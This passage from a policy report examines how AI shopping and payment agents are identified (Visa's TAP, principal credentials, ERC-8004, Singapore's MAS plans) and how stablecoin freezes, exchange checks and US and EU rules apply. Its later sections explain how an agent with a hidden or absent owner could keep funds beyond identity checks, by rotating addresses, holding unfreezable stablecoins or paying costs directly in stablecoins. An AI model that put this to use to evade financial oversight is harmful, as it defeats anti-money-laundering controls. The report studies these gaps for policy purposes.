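2. The agent's software signs each request to a merchant's website with the matching private key. The signed data include the web address, the time, an expiry time and a number for single use, so that nobody can copy the request and send it again later.
3. The merchant reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed, using the contents of the request. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes this as the merchant's main task, but a company that handles the merchant's web traffic can do it instead.
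4. The merchant looks up the public key named in the request and uses it to check the signature, which is the last step in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent's message also indicates whether the agent is seeking product details or making a purchase. The message can include payment details and data showing whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant.

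The merchant therefore learns that Visa has approved the agent. It can recognise the principal only if that person is already a customer. When the agent pays with a Visa card, this gap matters little because the card's issuer knows who the cardholder is. But TAP itself doesn't move money, as Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol TAP Explained* points out. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa is working with Coinbase to make TAP compatible with x402. A merchant could then receive stablecoins from an approved agent without anyone having checked whose they were.

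Visa can revoke its approval of an agent by removing the agent's key from the directory. Merchants that look up the key on every visit would notice immediately, but those that keep a copy of the key would accept the agent until they updated their copy.

A thief who stole the private key could pose as the agent until then. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* notes that the same key signs the request, the consumer data and the payment data, so the thief could forge all three. The thief would still need a working card or wallet to buy anything. The damage would be greatest if a large provider used one key for all its users, because Visa could not revoke the key without locking out every honest user.

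### Credentials that identify the principal

In a second design, the agent carries a signed statement about the person or company behind it (the principal). Under KYAPay, Skyfire issues this statement. The principal sets up an account and gives identifying details. Before a purchase, the agent asks Skyfire for a token, a small signed file that contains information about the principal and the agent, names the intended seller and gives an expiry time. The seller checks the signature using Skyfire's public key. The same token can also authorise a payment.

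Participants at the June roundtable discussed a version in which the user signs the agent's credential. It would use the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for verifiable credentials, which are digital documents that the recipient can check without contacting the issuer. A wallet issuer would vouch for the user, the user would vouch for the agent, and the seller would check both signatures.

This arrangement suits agents that exist for only a few minutes. According to Clifford Chance, anyone can create millions of wallets within seconds, so a list of known wallets would soon be out of date. A principal could give each short-lived agent its own credential, and every credential would trace back to the same person.

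Short expiry times limit how long an unwanted credential remains useful. For longer-lived credentials, the issuer can publish a status list with one bit per credential and revoke a credential by changing its bit from 0 to 1. This works only if the seller checks the list.

What a thief could do depends on what they stole. Anyone who has a simple token can use it, but only at the named seller and until it expires. If the issuer has tied the credential to the agent's private key, the thief needs that key too. The worst case is the theft of the issuer's signing key, because the thief could then invent verified principals, and sellers would have to stop trusting every credential signed with that key.

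Even if no credential is stolen, the seller depends on the issuer's original identity check. An issuer that confirmed only an email address offers much less assurance than one that examined a passport. But a money mule with a genuine passport could pass either check and then lend the credential to someone else's agent.

Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* argues that current standards verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind the action. Incode sells identity checks, including a KYA product, so it benefits if others agree. The criticism applies reasonably well to TAP, but much less to a principal credential from a careful issuer.

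### A public registry with ratings

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard with no central issuer. Its four authors worked at the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, describes it as a set of registries for agents' identity, reputation and validation that could help people decide which agents may act.

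Anyone with a wallet can register an agent, and nobody reviews the application. The identity contract gives the agent a unique, numbered blockchain token and links it to a file that describes the agent's services. After a purchase, the customer can post a rating to the reputation contract, which rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner. The validation contract records the results of tests by third parties, such as repeating the agent's calculation. The next customer reads these records and decides which raters to believe.

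An owner can easily get round the ban on rating their own agent by using another wallet. The standard acknowledges that people may inflate ratings with fake identities, and its summary function requires users to choose whose ratings to count. This helps customers who already know some trustworthy raters, but not newcomers.

No authority can cancel a registration for misconduct, though owners can mark their agents as inactive and raters can withdraw their own ratings. Someone who stole an owner's key could transfer the agent's number to another wallet, along with its good reputation. An owner could also sell the number, and a customer who looked only at the ratings might not notice the change of owner.

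The data seller could join this registry for the price of a network fee and receive honest praise from its customers. Its owner could be hidden or dead, and the ratings would be just as good. None of the three designs answers all four questions:

| Scheme | Which software | Who the principal is | What the agent may do | How it has behaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The holder of a key that Visa has listed | Known to the merchant only if already a customer | Whether it has come to browse or buy | No record beyond Visa's approval |
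| Principal credential | The agent described in the credential | Yes, if the issuer checked properly | Limits, if the issuer or user included any | Usually no record |
| ERC-8004 | The holder of a registered number | No | No | Ratings and test results, some perhaps fake |

### Ant International, Mastercard and Visa

With several competing schemes, an agent's developer might have to apply separately to each payment network. The roundtable participants worried about competing schemes because a seller would struggle to judge a dozen different signs of approval. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a framework to make their schemes compatible. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects merchants to digital wallets, so the work covers wallets as well as cards.

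The companies want to trace each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, assess agents against shared security and behaviour requirements, and monitor agents' transactions after approval. They plan to do this in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank.

The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* quotes Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, as saying that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard. But under the more cautious joint announcement, each network would keep its own verification and decisions, so a shared registration might spare developers some paperwork without guaranteeing acceptance.

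The word "operator" leaves a larger gap. If a company runs a shopping agent for a million people, the framework could trace a purchase to that company without identifying the person who ordered it. The issuer can supply the name for card payments, but with stablecoins an investigator would depend on the operator having kept good records of its users. The announcement contains no timetable or technical specification that would settle this.

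### What Singapore's central bank expects

MAS's work covers both agents that banks run and agents that act for banks' customers. In July 2026, MAS and eight companies published a white paper on AI agents in finance, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The companies, listed in PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026), include Ant International, Circle, Mastercard and Visa, all of which sell services for agents.

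SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the system first compares the agent with its entry in a registry. It then checks the proposed action against the bank's rules, the law and any mandate from the user. The system can carry out the action, carry it out but flag it for review, pause it for a human decision or refuse it. It records the result in a log that reveals tampering. The system would stop a transfer by an unregistered program before checking the amount.

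Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out those expectations in separate AI risk guidelines, issued on 7 October. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the guidelines say institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, cover AI from outside suppliers and match their controls to the risk. A written reply to parliament in August had confirmed that the guidelines would include agents.

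The guidelines take effect in October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet some parts. MAS will also consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). For now, Singaporean banks know they must manage the risks of their agents, but they have no detailed official rulebook.

The white paper included lessons on customers' agents, and MAS took these further on 19 November, when its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give agents their login details and announced a common KYA protocol as part of SAFR's next phase. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that the protocol will tell a bank who the agent is and whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and where it comes from and how reliable it is. That would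 answer all four questions, which none of the three designs does alone. The bank would then decide what to let the agent do and open a dedicated channel for it.

The protocol does not exist yet. Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, describes MAS's role as facilitating the protocol's development and notes that many institutions have no terms or channels for agents. MAS also plans a supervised trial (a "sandbox") in which agents would pay with tokenised bank deposits or stablecoins. Participating banks and payment companies would have to verify each agent's identity and authority before carrying out its payments. This would extend identity checks to stablecoin payments, but only those that agents send through a participating firm.

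### The IMF note and the absence of a legal duty

In their IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe ask regulators to "consider the implications" of moving from KYC to KYA requirements, under which financial bots would have compulsory identities linked to legal entities. They state that they are not proposing prescriptive policy, and the IMF's disclaimer attributes the views to them. Some accounts make the note sound more forceful than it is. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that the note calls on regulators to make the change, and Incode describes it in similar terms.

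The paper's main contribution is a model with three layers. In the first, an AI agent works out what its user wants and proposes a payment. In the second, ordinary software with fixed rules checks the agent's identity, its mandate and any legal restrictions. The third layer settles the payment and accepts only instructions that have passed the second. The paper recommends confining unpredictable AI systems mostly to the first layer, because settlement often cannot be reversed. It also recommends human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, but acknowledges that the delays could cause problems.

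The model describes how payments ought to work. A bank can enforce the order of the layers because customers' payments go through its systems. The USDC contract, however, settles any payment with a valid signature unless Circle has blocked an address. An agent with its own key can skip the second layer, so a KYA check in that layer would be optional.

No country appears to legally require an agent to present a KYA credential or a seller to ask for one. Banks' existing duties concern the people and companies they serve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, which relies on industry-led standards. The EU's AI Act requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not identify the agent or its principal to a merchant.

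Singapore has gone further than most countries in preparing for KYA, but its general rules for agents are voluntary too. The Infocomm Media Development Authority suggests in its agentic AI framework that organisations keep agents traceable through identity management and access control. In May 2026, a member of parliament asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards. The ministry's reply, MDDI (2026), describes the framework as guidance.

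### When it pays to refuse an unverified agent

A credential lets an honest agent prove its identity. It keeps other agents out only where sellers refuse agents without one. Without a legal duty to refuse them, sellers will consider how much refusing would cost.

Merchants that take cards often block agents by default. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* argues that card fraud systems flag agents because they operate continuously and retry quickly, as attackers do. It offers no figures, but if it is right, a credential helps honest agents get past these checks. A seller that uses x402 will by default sell to any wallet that pays, so requiring a credential means turning away paying customers without one.

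A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let m be the seller's profit on a good sale, L its loss on a bad one, and q the share of sales to unverified agents that turn out bad. Accepting these agents pays when:

(1 − q) × m > q × L

or, rearranged, when:

q < m / (m + L)

Suppose an airline makes $10 on a $180 ticket and loses the full $180 if the cardholder disputes the payment after the flight. If more than about 5% (10/190) of unverified agents used a stolen card, the airline would do better to refuse them all.

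Now suppose the data seller charges one cent for a record that costs it a tenth of a cent to deliver. It makes 0.9 cents on a good sale and loses 0.1 cents if a buyer gets the record without paying, so it should serve unverified agents as long as fewer than 90% of them cheat. A buyer who pays with stolen stablecoins may cost the seller nothing, because nobody can reverse the payment.

The calculation leaves out some risks. American sellers have to comply with sanctions. A server company may also face complaints if a customer uses its machines to attack others, so it has more reason than the data seller to ask for a credential. But either seller may lose honest customers if it asks for one, because some would rather go elsewhere than apply, especially for a one-cent purchase.

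Payment networks can change merchants' incentives by changing who bears the cost of fraud. In online card payments, a merchant that uses the 3-D Secure check, which often sends the cardholder to their bank for approval, can usually pass that cost to the card issuer. A network could offer the same protection for sales to verified agents, leaving merchants to bear fraud losses only on sales to unverified ones. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend that networks set clear liability rules for payments that AI agents start.

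The roundtable participants expected a certification scheme like PCI DSS, the security standard that card networks impose on merchants by contract. They thought uncertified agents would continue to operate on a small scale, but few sellers in the regulated economy would deal with them. This is plausible for cards, because a network can penalise a merchant that breaks its rules, but no comparable body can impose a rule on everyone who accepts a stablecoin.

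Refusal also has to be widespread to have much effect. If 95 of 100 server companies demand a credential, the other five gain the customers that the rest turn away and can charge more. An agent with a hidden principal might then have less choice and pay higher prices, but it could still get server time. KYA would make the boundary of the agent economy easier to cross for agents with identified principals. For other agents, it would mostly raise the price of crossing rather than prevent it.

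Sellers may also refuse agents for commercial reasons. The roundtable participants predicted that merchants would gain considerable market power by deciding which agents could shop with them. Mastercard (2026) advertises its new tools partly as a way to help merchants decide which agents should have access to their products. A shop could use the same controls to keep out a rival's honest agent.

### Privacy and exclusion

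The roundtable notes describe agent identity as a clash between the internet's privacy norms and the banking system's need for identification. A person can visit two shops without either learning about the visit to the other, but if an agent presents the same credential in both, the shops can combine their records. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a day would leave a detailed account of its principal's life. ERC-8004 has a different problem, which is that its ratings are public and cannot be erased from the blockchain.

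Supporters of credentials reply that a seller rarely needs a name. An agent could prove that a trusted issuer had checked its principal without revealing the principal's identity, and could use a different identifier at each shop. Status lists can also protect privacy, because the seller downloads a list covering many thousands of credentials and the issuer can't tell which one the seller is checking.

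This reply is reassuring about curious shops, but less so about governments and hackers. Investigators can find the principal after a crime only if somebody keeps a record linking the credential to a name, and that record could leak or be used for other purposes. Without it, the credential shows that the principal once passed a check but does not help to trace the money. Griffin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop that brought together the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a system of identifiers for companies, and the developers of Curvy Protocol, a tool for private blockchain payments. The two sides are at least trying to solve the problem together.

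The other objection is that some people can't get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Programmers who run open-source agents on their own computers may have documents but no company to sponsor them through a network's approval process. The roundtable participants also feared that the market would settle on a few trusted providers that customers would find hard to leave.

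The usual answer is to match the check to the risk. Chia argued that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger assurance, and a roundtable participant asked for regulatory relief for businesses with few transactions. Under this approach, a student whose agent buys a few cents' worth of data would need no credential, while a company's treasury agent would need one backed by thorough checks.

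Such an exemption would need to limit an agent's total payments as well as the size of each one. Most x402 payments are for less than ten cents, so a per-payment limit alone would exempt most of the trade that KYA is supposed to cover. The data seller could earn its whole $10,000 without any customer having to show a credential. A limit on the total would prevent this only if somebody could tell which wallets belonged to the same owner.

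## Identity checks and freezes at stablecoin issuers and exchanges

If no customer asked the data seller for a credential, its $10,000 could build up in an unhosted wallet without any firm knowing who owned it. The owner would normally have to show identification to turn the money into dollars. Until then, the strongest control over the money is the stablecoin issuer's power to freeze it.

### Turning stablecoins into bank money

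To sell the $10,000 on an exchange, the data seller's owner has to open an account and pass an identity check. Exchanges also check where tokens came from, many of them with software that rates an address by its links to known thefts, scams and sanctioned wallets. The data seller's address would show thousands of tiny payments from unlabelled addresses, which is normal for an agent that sells data but would look odd for a person. The exchange might hold the money until the owner explained the payments.

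US identification rules are looser for exchanges than for banks. Most US exchanges are money transmitters. According to the June 2026 Federal Register proposal on stablecoin issuers, money transmitters don't have to run a customer identification program, although they must verify identity for certain transactions. Large exchanges identify their account holders anyway, partly because they must run anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious activity.

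Some foreign exchanges check much less. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed in April, describes financial firms that hold accounts with stablecoin issuers and are based in countries with lax anti-money-laundering standards. These firms convert local currency into stablecoins for customers the issuer doesn't know, and those customers can launder the stablecoins and eventually exchange them for dollars.

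Circle normally redeems USDC only for institutions, but the June proposal also covers issuers redeeming tokens for individuals who bought them elsewhere. Such a redemption could make the individual the issuer's customer, and the issuer would then have to collect much the same details as a bank does. A virtual office would not count as a company's address, so an agent-run company with no premises might fail the identity check.

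The proposal would let issuers accept some private digital credentials as part of verifying a customer. A KYA provider that had checked a principal might therefore save the issuer some work, but the issuer would still need the principal's name and identification number.

In the European Union, anyone who holds a stablecoin tied to a single official currency has a legal right to redeem it at face value with its issuer. A European owner of the data seller could therefore also cash out through the issuer, though the issuer would still check the owner's identity before paying.

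### The Travel Rule

The Travel Rule requires information about the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer between financial firms or virtual asset service providers (VASPs), businesses such as exchanges that trade, transfer or hold crypto for others. If a customer of one US exchange sends $5,000 in USDC to a customer of another, the first exchange must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, along with what it knows about the recipient. Exchanges send these details through separate messaging systems. The second exchange can compare the recipient's name with its own records.

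The US rule starts at $3,000. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers across the US border and stating explicitly that the rule covers crypto. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the plan drew nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, and that its withdrawal took effect on 9 November 2026. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* calls the plan controversial.

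The Travel Rule still applies to crypto despite the withdrawal. FinCEN has applied the rule to virtual currency through guidance since 2019, and the April proposal would add stablecoin payments to the definition of a "transmittal order", the kind of instruction the rule covers.

The rule has little effect on agents with unhosted wallets because it works only when a firm handles each end of the transfer. If the data seller sends $10,000 to its owner's exchange account, there is no sending firm to supply the information. If the data seller pays another agent's unhosted wallet, no firm is involved at either end. FATF accepts that no firm is responsible for checking such transfers. Even if every agent used a hosted wallet, a typical x402 payment would be far below the US threshold.

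FATF reported in July 2026 that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed Travel Rule laws, compared with 73% in its 2025 survey, but that enforcement lagged behind. These figures don't show how many exchanges send the required information. An exchange that follows the rule may receive tokens from one that doesn't, and then has to decide whether to turn the business away.

### How a freeze works

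Freezing is an issuer's use of its token contract to stop an address from moving its stablecoins. In the version of the USDC contract that Circle introduced on Ethereum in 2023, each address has an entry of 256 bits. The first bit records whether Circle has blocked the address, and the other 255 hold the balance:

entry = b × 2²⁵⁵ + balance

Here b is 0 for an ordinary address and 1 for a blocked one. The contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so the data seller's balance of $10,000 appears as 10,000,000,000. A freeze takes four steps:

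1. Circle decides to block the address, for example because a court has ordered it or because the address is on the US sanctions list.
2. Circle sends an instruction to the contract from an address that has permission to block others.
3. The contract changes b from 0 to 1. The balance stays the same, and anyone can see on the blockchain that Circle has blocked the address.
4. When somebody later submits a transfer to or from the address, the contract reads b and rejects the transfer.

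The agent's private key still produces valid signatures, but the contract no longer acts on them. This also stops x402 payments. The freeze doesn't affect ether or other stablecoins at the address. USDC has a separate contract on each blockchain, so Circle has to block an address on every blockchain where that address holds USDC. Circle can reverse the freeze by changing b back to 0.

Tether's original Ethereum contract for its stablecoin, USDT, stops a blocked address from sending tokens but not from receiving them. It also lets Tether destroy ("burn") the tokens at that address. Issuers sometimes create replacement tokens at another address to return money to victims of crime, according to FinCEN and OFAC. The 2023 USDC contract has no function for burning a blocked balance, but Circle can upgrade the contract's code.

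A freeze is useful only if the issuer knows which address to block and acts before the money leaves. It also covers an address's whole balance. If a thief's agent spends $50 of stolen USDC on data from a seller with a $10,000 balance, Circle has to freeze all $10,000 or none of it. A shop with a few known customers can reduce the risk of a freeze, but an agent that sells to thousands of strangers at a cent each can hardly investigate them all.

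To recover frozen money, the owner would have to contact Circle and probably prove their identity. A hidden principal might rather lose $10,000 than do so. If no one directs the agent, there may be nobody with legal standing to object. A freeze can therefore stop money that has no identifiable owner, whereas an identity check works only when somebody tries to convert the money.

However, freezing one address does not shut down the data seller's business. The software can generate another address and give it to the next customers for payment. The issuer would have to link the new address to the old one before it could freeze the new one too.

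### Stablecoins that nobody can freeze

Some stablecoins have no freeze function. Dai, an older stablecoin on Ethereum, has no list of blocked addresses in its token contract. Users create Dai by depositing other assets as collateral in a set of contracts. Dai's backing has included large amounts of USDC, which Circle could freeze in the contracts that hold it, but that would hurt every holder of Dai, so it is a poor way to stop a single agent.

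Liquity's stablecoin, LUSD, is backed only by ether, and nobody can change its contracts. No company can block an LUSD holder or freeze the collateral.

These tokens are less useful to an agent than USDC. Nearly all x402 sellers ask for USDC, so a data seller that kept its savings in LUSD to avoid a freeze would have to trade it for USDC before buying from them. LUSD's small market makes it hard to trade large amounts at a good price.

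Dai and LUSD could well fall outside new US law, which covers only "payment stablecoins", broadly those whose issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money. FinCEN and OFAC note that not every stablecoin will qualify and that it is not yet settled which ones do.

### US law in December 2026

The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins (GENIUS) Act became law in July 2025. It treats permitted issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions for AML purposes. They can be subsidiaries of banks or credit unions, or companies with federal or state approval. Federal agencies have spent 2026 writing the detailed rules:

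| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on money in unhosted wallets |
|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act | Takes effect on 18 January 2027 | Issuers must be able to freeze it |
| April proposal on AML and sanctions | Apparently not final | Issuers would freeze but not monitor |
| June proposal on customer identification | Apparently not final | Issuers would identify only direct customers |
| August proposal on exchanges | A proposal when announced | May limit which stablecoins exchanges offer |
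| OCC rule on reserves, redemption and custody | Final, effective 18 January 2027 | Leaves AML to other rules |
| 2020 proposal on unhosted wallets | Withdrawn in October 2026 | None |

The Act allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it is technically able to obey a "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or block them. The order must be final, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to appeal. A court could therefore order Circle to freeze the data seller's address. An order to freeze the address of every agent whose owner was unknown would be much harder to fit to this definition.

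Under the April proposal, a stablecoin issuer would have to monitor its direct customers and report suspicious activity, but would not have to do either for transfers between other holders of its tokens. FinCEN's preliminary view is that the burden of reporting on those transfers could outweigh the benefit. Issuers would still have to be able to freeze any holder's tokens and obey lawful orders about any holder, because the Act itself requires this and these are the measures issuers can take most directly.

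Sanctions also already apply to everyone. FinCEN and OFAC consider a US issuer to be providing a prohibited service if it lets a sanctioned person trade through its token contract. The issuer must block the tokens and report them within ten business days. It can face a civil penalty even if it had no reason to know who the person was, although OFAC counts a good compliance program in its favour. Issuers therefore have a reason to screen addresses whose owners they have no duty to identify.

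The June proposal would require issuers to identify only people and companies that have a formal relationship with them, such as those who redeem tokens directly with the issuer or keep them in its custody. Owning the issuer's stablecoins, or sending them through its token contract, would not make someone a customer. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies preliminarily rejected a "global" requirement as unfeasible.

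The agencies reasoned that the word "customer" in the Act implies a direct relationship, as it does in the rules for banks and brokers. They also noted that a token contract doesn't supply the information needed to verify anyone. If each transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify users worldwide, which the agencies considered "nearly impossible" and potentially crippling for the industry. They asked for public comment on this assessment.

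The Act bars exchanges and similar firms from offering people in the United States a payment stablecoin unless its issuer has US permission or meets the conditions for foreign issuers. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, which raised new questions about foreign-issued stablecoins. If the rule makes exchanges cautious, they may drop tokens whose issuers cannot or will not freeze them.

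The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has finished its main stablecoin rule. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) explains that the rule sets standards for reserves, redemption, custody and risk management but leaves anti-money-laundering and sanctions requirements to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. In its announcement, which appears in Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), the OCC praises the Act for strengthening the country's position as "the crypto capital of the world".

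The comment period closed on 9 June for the April proposal and on 21 August for the June proposal. Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December, six weeks before the Act takes effect. FinCEN already regulates issuers as money transmitters, so in the meantime they must still run AML programs, keep records and report suspicious activity.

On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) also withdrew its most direct attempt to monitor unhosted wallets, a proposal from December 2020. The proposal would have required banks and exchanges to verify customers who moved more than $3,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, keep records of those transfers, and report any above $10,000. The data seller's transfer of exactly $10,000 would have required a record but no report. The same day, FinCEN withdrew a proposal on services that mix users' crypto to hide its origin, and it described both withdrawals as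 part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

### EU rules on unhosted wallets and anonymous accounts

Since 30 December 2024, the EU's version of the Travel Rule has applied to crypto transfers of any size between firms. When a customer sends crypto to an unhosted wallet or receives it from one, the firm must collect information about both sender and recipient. If the transfer is worth more than €1,000, the firm must also assess whether its customer owns or controls the wallet.

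A customer can show control of a wallet by signing a message with its private key or by sending a small agreed amount from it. The data seller's software could do either within seconds on its owner's behalf, but the exchange would still have a record connecting the wallet's address to a named person. Because the blockchain is public, investigators could use that record to attribute months of earlier payments to the data seller's owner. They would also need other evidence that the owner had controlled the wallet throughout, since somebody else could have a copy of the key.

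The EU rule does not cover transfers between two unhosted wallets when no crypto firm takes part. It mainly makes more information available at exit points and adds no checks inside the agent economy.

A second EU regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, prohibits banks and crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that conceal the customer's transactions, including through cryptocurrencies designed for privacy. The regulation exempts companies that supply wallet software or hardware if they have no access to or control over their users' crypto. People and their agents can still create an unhosted wallet without identification, although some headlines have described the regulation as a ban on anonymous wallets.

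The ban's effect on wallets that combine features of hosted and unhosted ones is less clear. EU law defines custody to include control of the means of access to a client's crypto. A company that holds one of two key shares can prevent a payment but cannot make one alone, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as control. If regulators decide it does, an email address would no longer be enough to open such a wallet in the EU.

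### The dispute over transfers between wallets

Banks and crypto companies disagree over the limits of the June proposal. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that a stablecoin may pass through several wallets and intermediaries before anyone tries to turn it back into dollars. Banking groups want identity checks to extend further into this secondary market. The Blockchain Association, a trade group for crypto companies, opposes applying them to transfers between wallets.

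A good argument for the banks' position is that issuers who check only their direct customers miss most of the people who use a stablecoin. A bank has to identify every customer who holds dollars with it, including those with very small balances. Lighter rules for stablecoins give issuers a cost advantage over banks and give criminals a reason to prefer stablecoins. The lax foreign firms in the April proposal also show that an issuer can identify its direct customer correctly and still know little about who is using the money.

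However, a wider duty would leave issuers holding identity records for everyone who used their tokens. If those records leaked, anyone could combine them with the public blockchain to see people's complete payment histories. Users who objected could move to foreign stablecoins or to tokens like LUSD that have no issuer to regulate. According to EconoTimes, some commenters warned that the $250 Travel Rule proposal could similarly push people who send money abroad towards options with less oversight.

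Wider checks are technically feasible, though the agencies claim they are nearly impossible. A token contract can block transfers to any address that is not on an approved list. Tokens in BlackRock's BUIDL fund already work this way, so only approved investors can hold them. An issuer could let exchanges and banks check their customers and add those customers' addresses to the list, so it would not have to verify every holder's identity itself.

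Such a list would strengthen the barrier around agent economies more than any measure now under consideration. Neither the data seller nor the agents that trade with it could receive any payment until a firm had identified their owners. But x402 depends on software being able to pay a stranger without registering first, so a stablecoin with an approved list would lose much of its advantage over a bank account. The restriction would also apply only to stablecoins whose issuers adopted it. The more realistic objections are the burden on lawful users and the likelihood that some trade would move to other tokens.

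Banks compete with stablecoins for deposits and payments, so they would benefit if stablecoins became harder to use, while the Blockchain Association's members earn more if stablecoins circulate freely. For now, policy favours the crypto companies, since the agencies have provisionally rejected wider identification and FinCEN has dropped its proposal on unhosted wallets.

### Which firms around an agent have AML duties

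In the United States, whether a wallet provider has AML duties depends largely on its control over the money. FinCEN's 2019 guidance lists four factors: who owns the crypto, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over it. A company is usually a money transmitter if it keeps an agent's keys and can move the money by itself, but not if it only supplies wallet software.

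Under the same guidance, FinCEN does not consider a wallet provider a money transmitter if its only role is to add a required second signature. By this reasoning, Circle's agent wallets would probably not create AML duties, because Circle holds one key share and cannot pay without the user. Circle still has AML duties as the issuer of USDC. Coinbase's agent wallets are harder to classify, because the key stays in hardware that Coinbase operates but cannot read. Both companies can stop a payment, so a company may have practical power over an agent's money without a legal duty to identify its owner.

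The GENIUS Act similarly excludes blockchain protocols, the computers that validate transactions and the developers of software for unhosted wallets from its definition of a "digital asset service provider". The June proposal repeats this definition with small changes.

An agent's developer normally has no AML duties for writing or selling the program, even if its purpose is to make payments. That changes if the developer runs the agent as a service, holds customers' money and sends it to others on the customers' instructions. An exception covers companies that move money only as a necessary part of selling something else. A research service whose agent buys data for its reports might qualify, while a service that pays customers' bills probably would not.

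The principal has no anti-money-laundering (AML) duties when an agent spends the principal's own money or sells the principal's own data, because FinCEN treats a person who uses virtual currency to buy or sell goods on their own behalf as a user. The owner of an agent that sells data doesn't have to identify the agent's customers, just as a market trader doesn't have to identify people who pay in cash.

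| Party | AML duties in the United States | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Yes | Deposits, sales and withdrawals on its platform |
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes, but under the proposals it would identify and monitor only direct customers | Any transfer of its token, if it can freeze |
| Wallet provider that controls the keys | Usually yes | Any payment from the wallet |
| Wallet provider that only adds a signature | Probably not | Payments that need its signature |
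| Publisher of wallet software | No | Nothing once the software is in use |
| x402 facilitator | Probably not, if it has no control over the money | Payments that go through it |
| Agent's developer | No, unless it moves money for customers as a business | Depends on its access to the agent |
| Principal | No, for its own money | Anything, while it controls the agent or the key |

The table omits the agent because AML duties fall on people and companies. Every American person or company in the table must still obey sanctions, and anyone who knowingly launders money can face prosecution. These rules forbid certain dealings but don't require a developer or principal to ask other people for identification.

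## Spending stablecoins without converting them to bank money

An exchange can ask who owns the data seller's $10,000 only if somebody brings the stablecoins there. If the agent pays a server company in stablecoins instead, it gets the same computing power as any other customer without dealing with a bank or exchange. Identity checks at redemption therefore become less effective as more sellers accept stablecoins.

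### What people and agents need money for

Most criminals want to pay for housing, food and cars, and the people who sell these things usually expect bank money or cash. FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who did nothing but deposit the stablecoin USDT, sell it immediately and withdraw rupees to their banks. India's financial intelligence unit found that Indians working in scam centres in Southeast Asia were sending their wages home this way. Their families needed rupees, so the money had to pass through an exchange that could investigate the account holders.

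An agent's main costs are computing power, data, software services and sometimes human labour. Suppose the data seller spends $500 a month: $300 on a server, $150 on an AI model and $50 on people who check its records. If C is its monthly cost and s is the share of that cost it can pay in stablecoins, the bank money it needs each month is:

(1 − s) × C

If the server company takes only cards, s is 0.4 and the agent needs $300 a month in bank money. If the agent finds a suitable server company that accepts stablecoins, s rises to 1 and the agent needs no bank money. Its $10,000 would then last 20 months even if it never sold another record.

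The agent needs only one suitable seller for each thing it buys. Redemption checks could therefore stop constraining some agents long before most shops accept stablecoins.

A human owner who runs the data seller for profit will probably want to spend that profit on ordinary things, and so will still face the identity check. Only the agent's running costs can be paid without it. An undirected agent has no owner to pay, so it can keep its whole surplus in stablecoins.

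The server company must pay its own bills in bank money, so it may sell the stablecoins on an exchange. The exchange will identify the server company, but by then the company has already supplied the agent. An investigator who follows the payment will find a lawful business and must then ask what it knows about its customer.

### What stablecoins can buy

Stablecoins can buy many of the things an agent needs, but sellers and payment firms differ in how much they ask about the payer:

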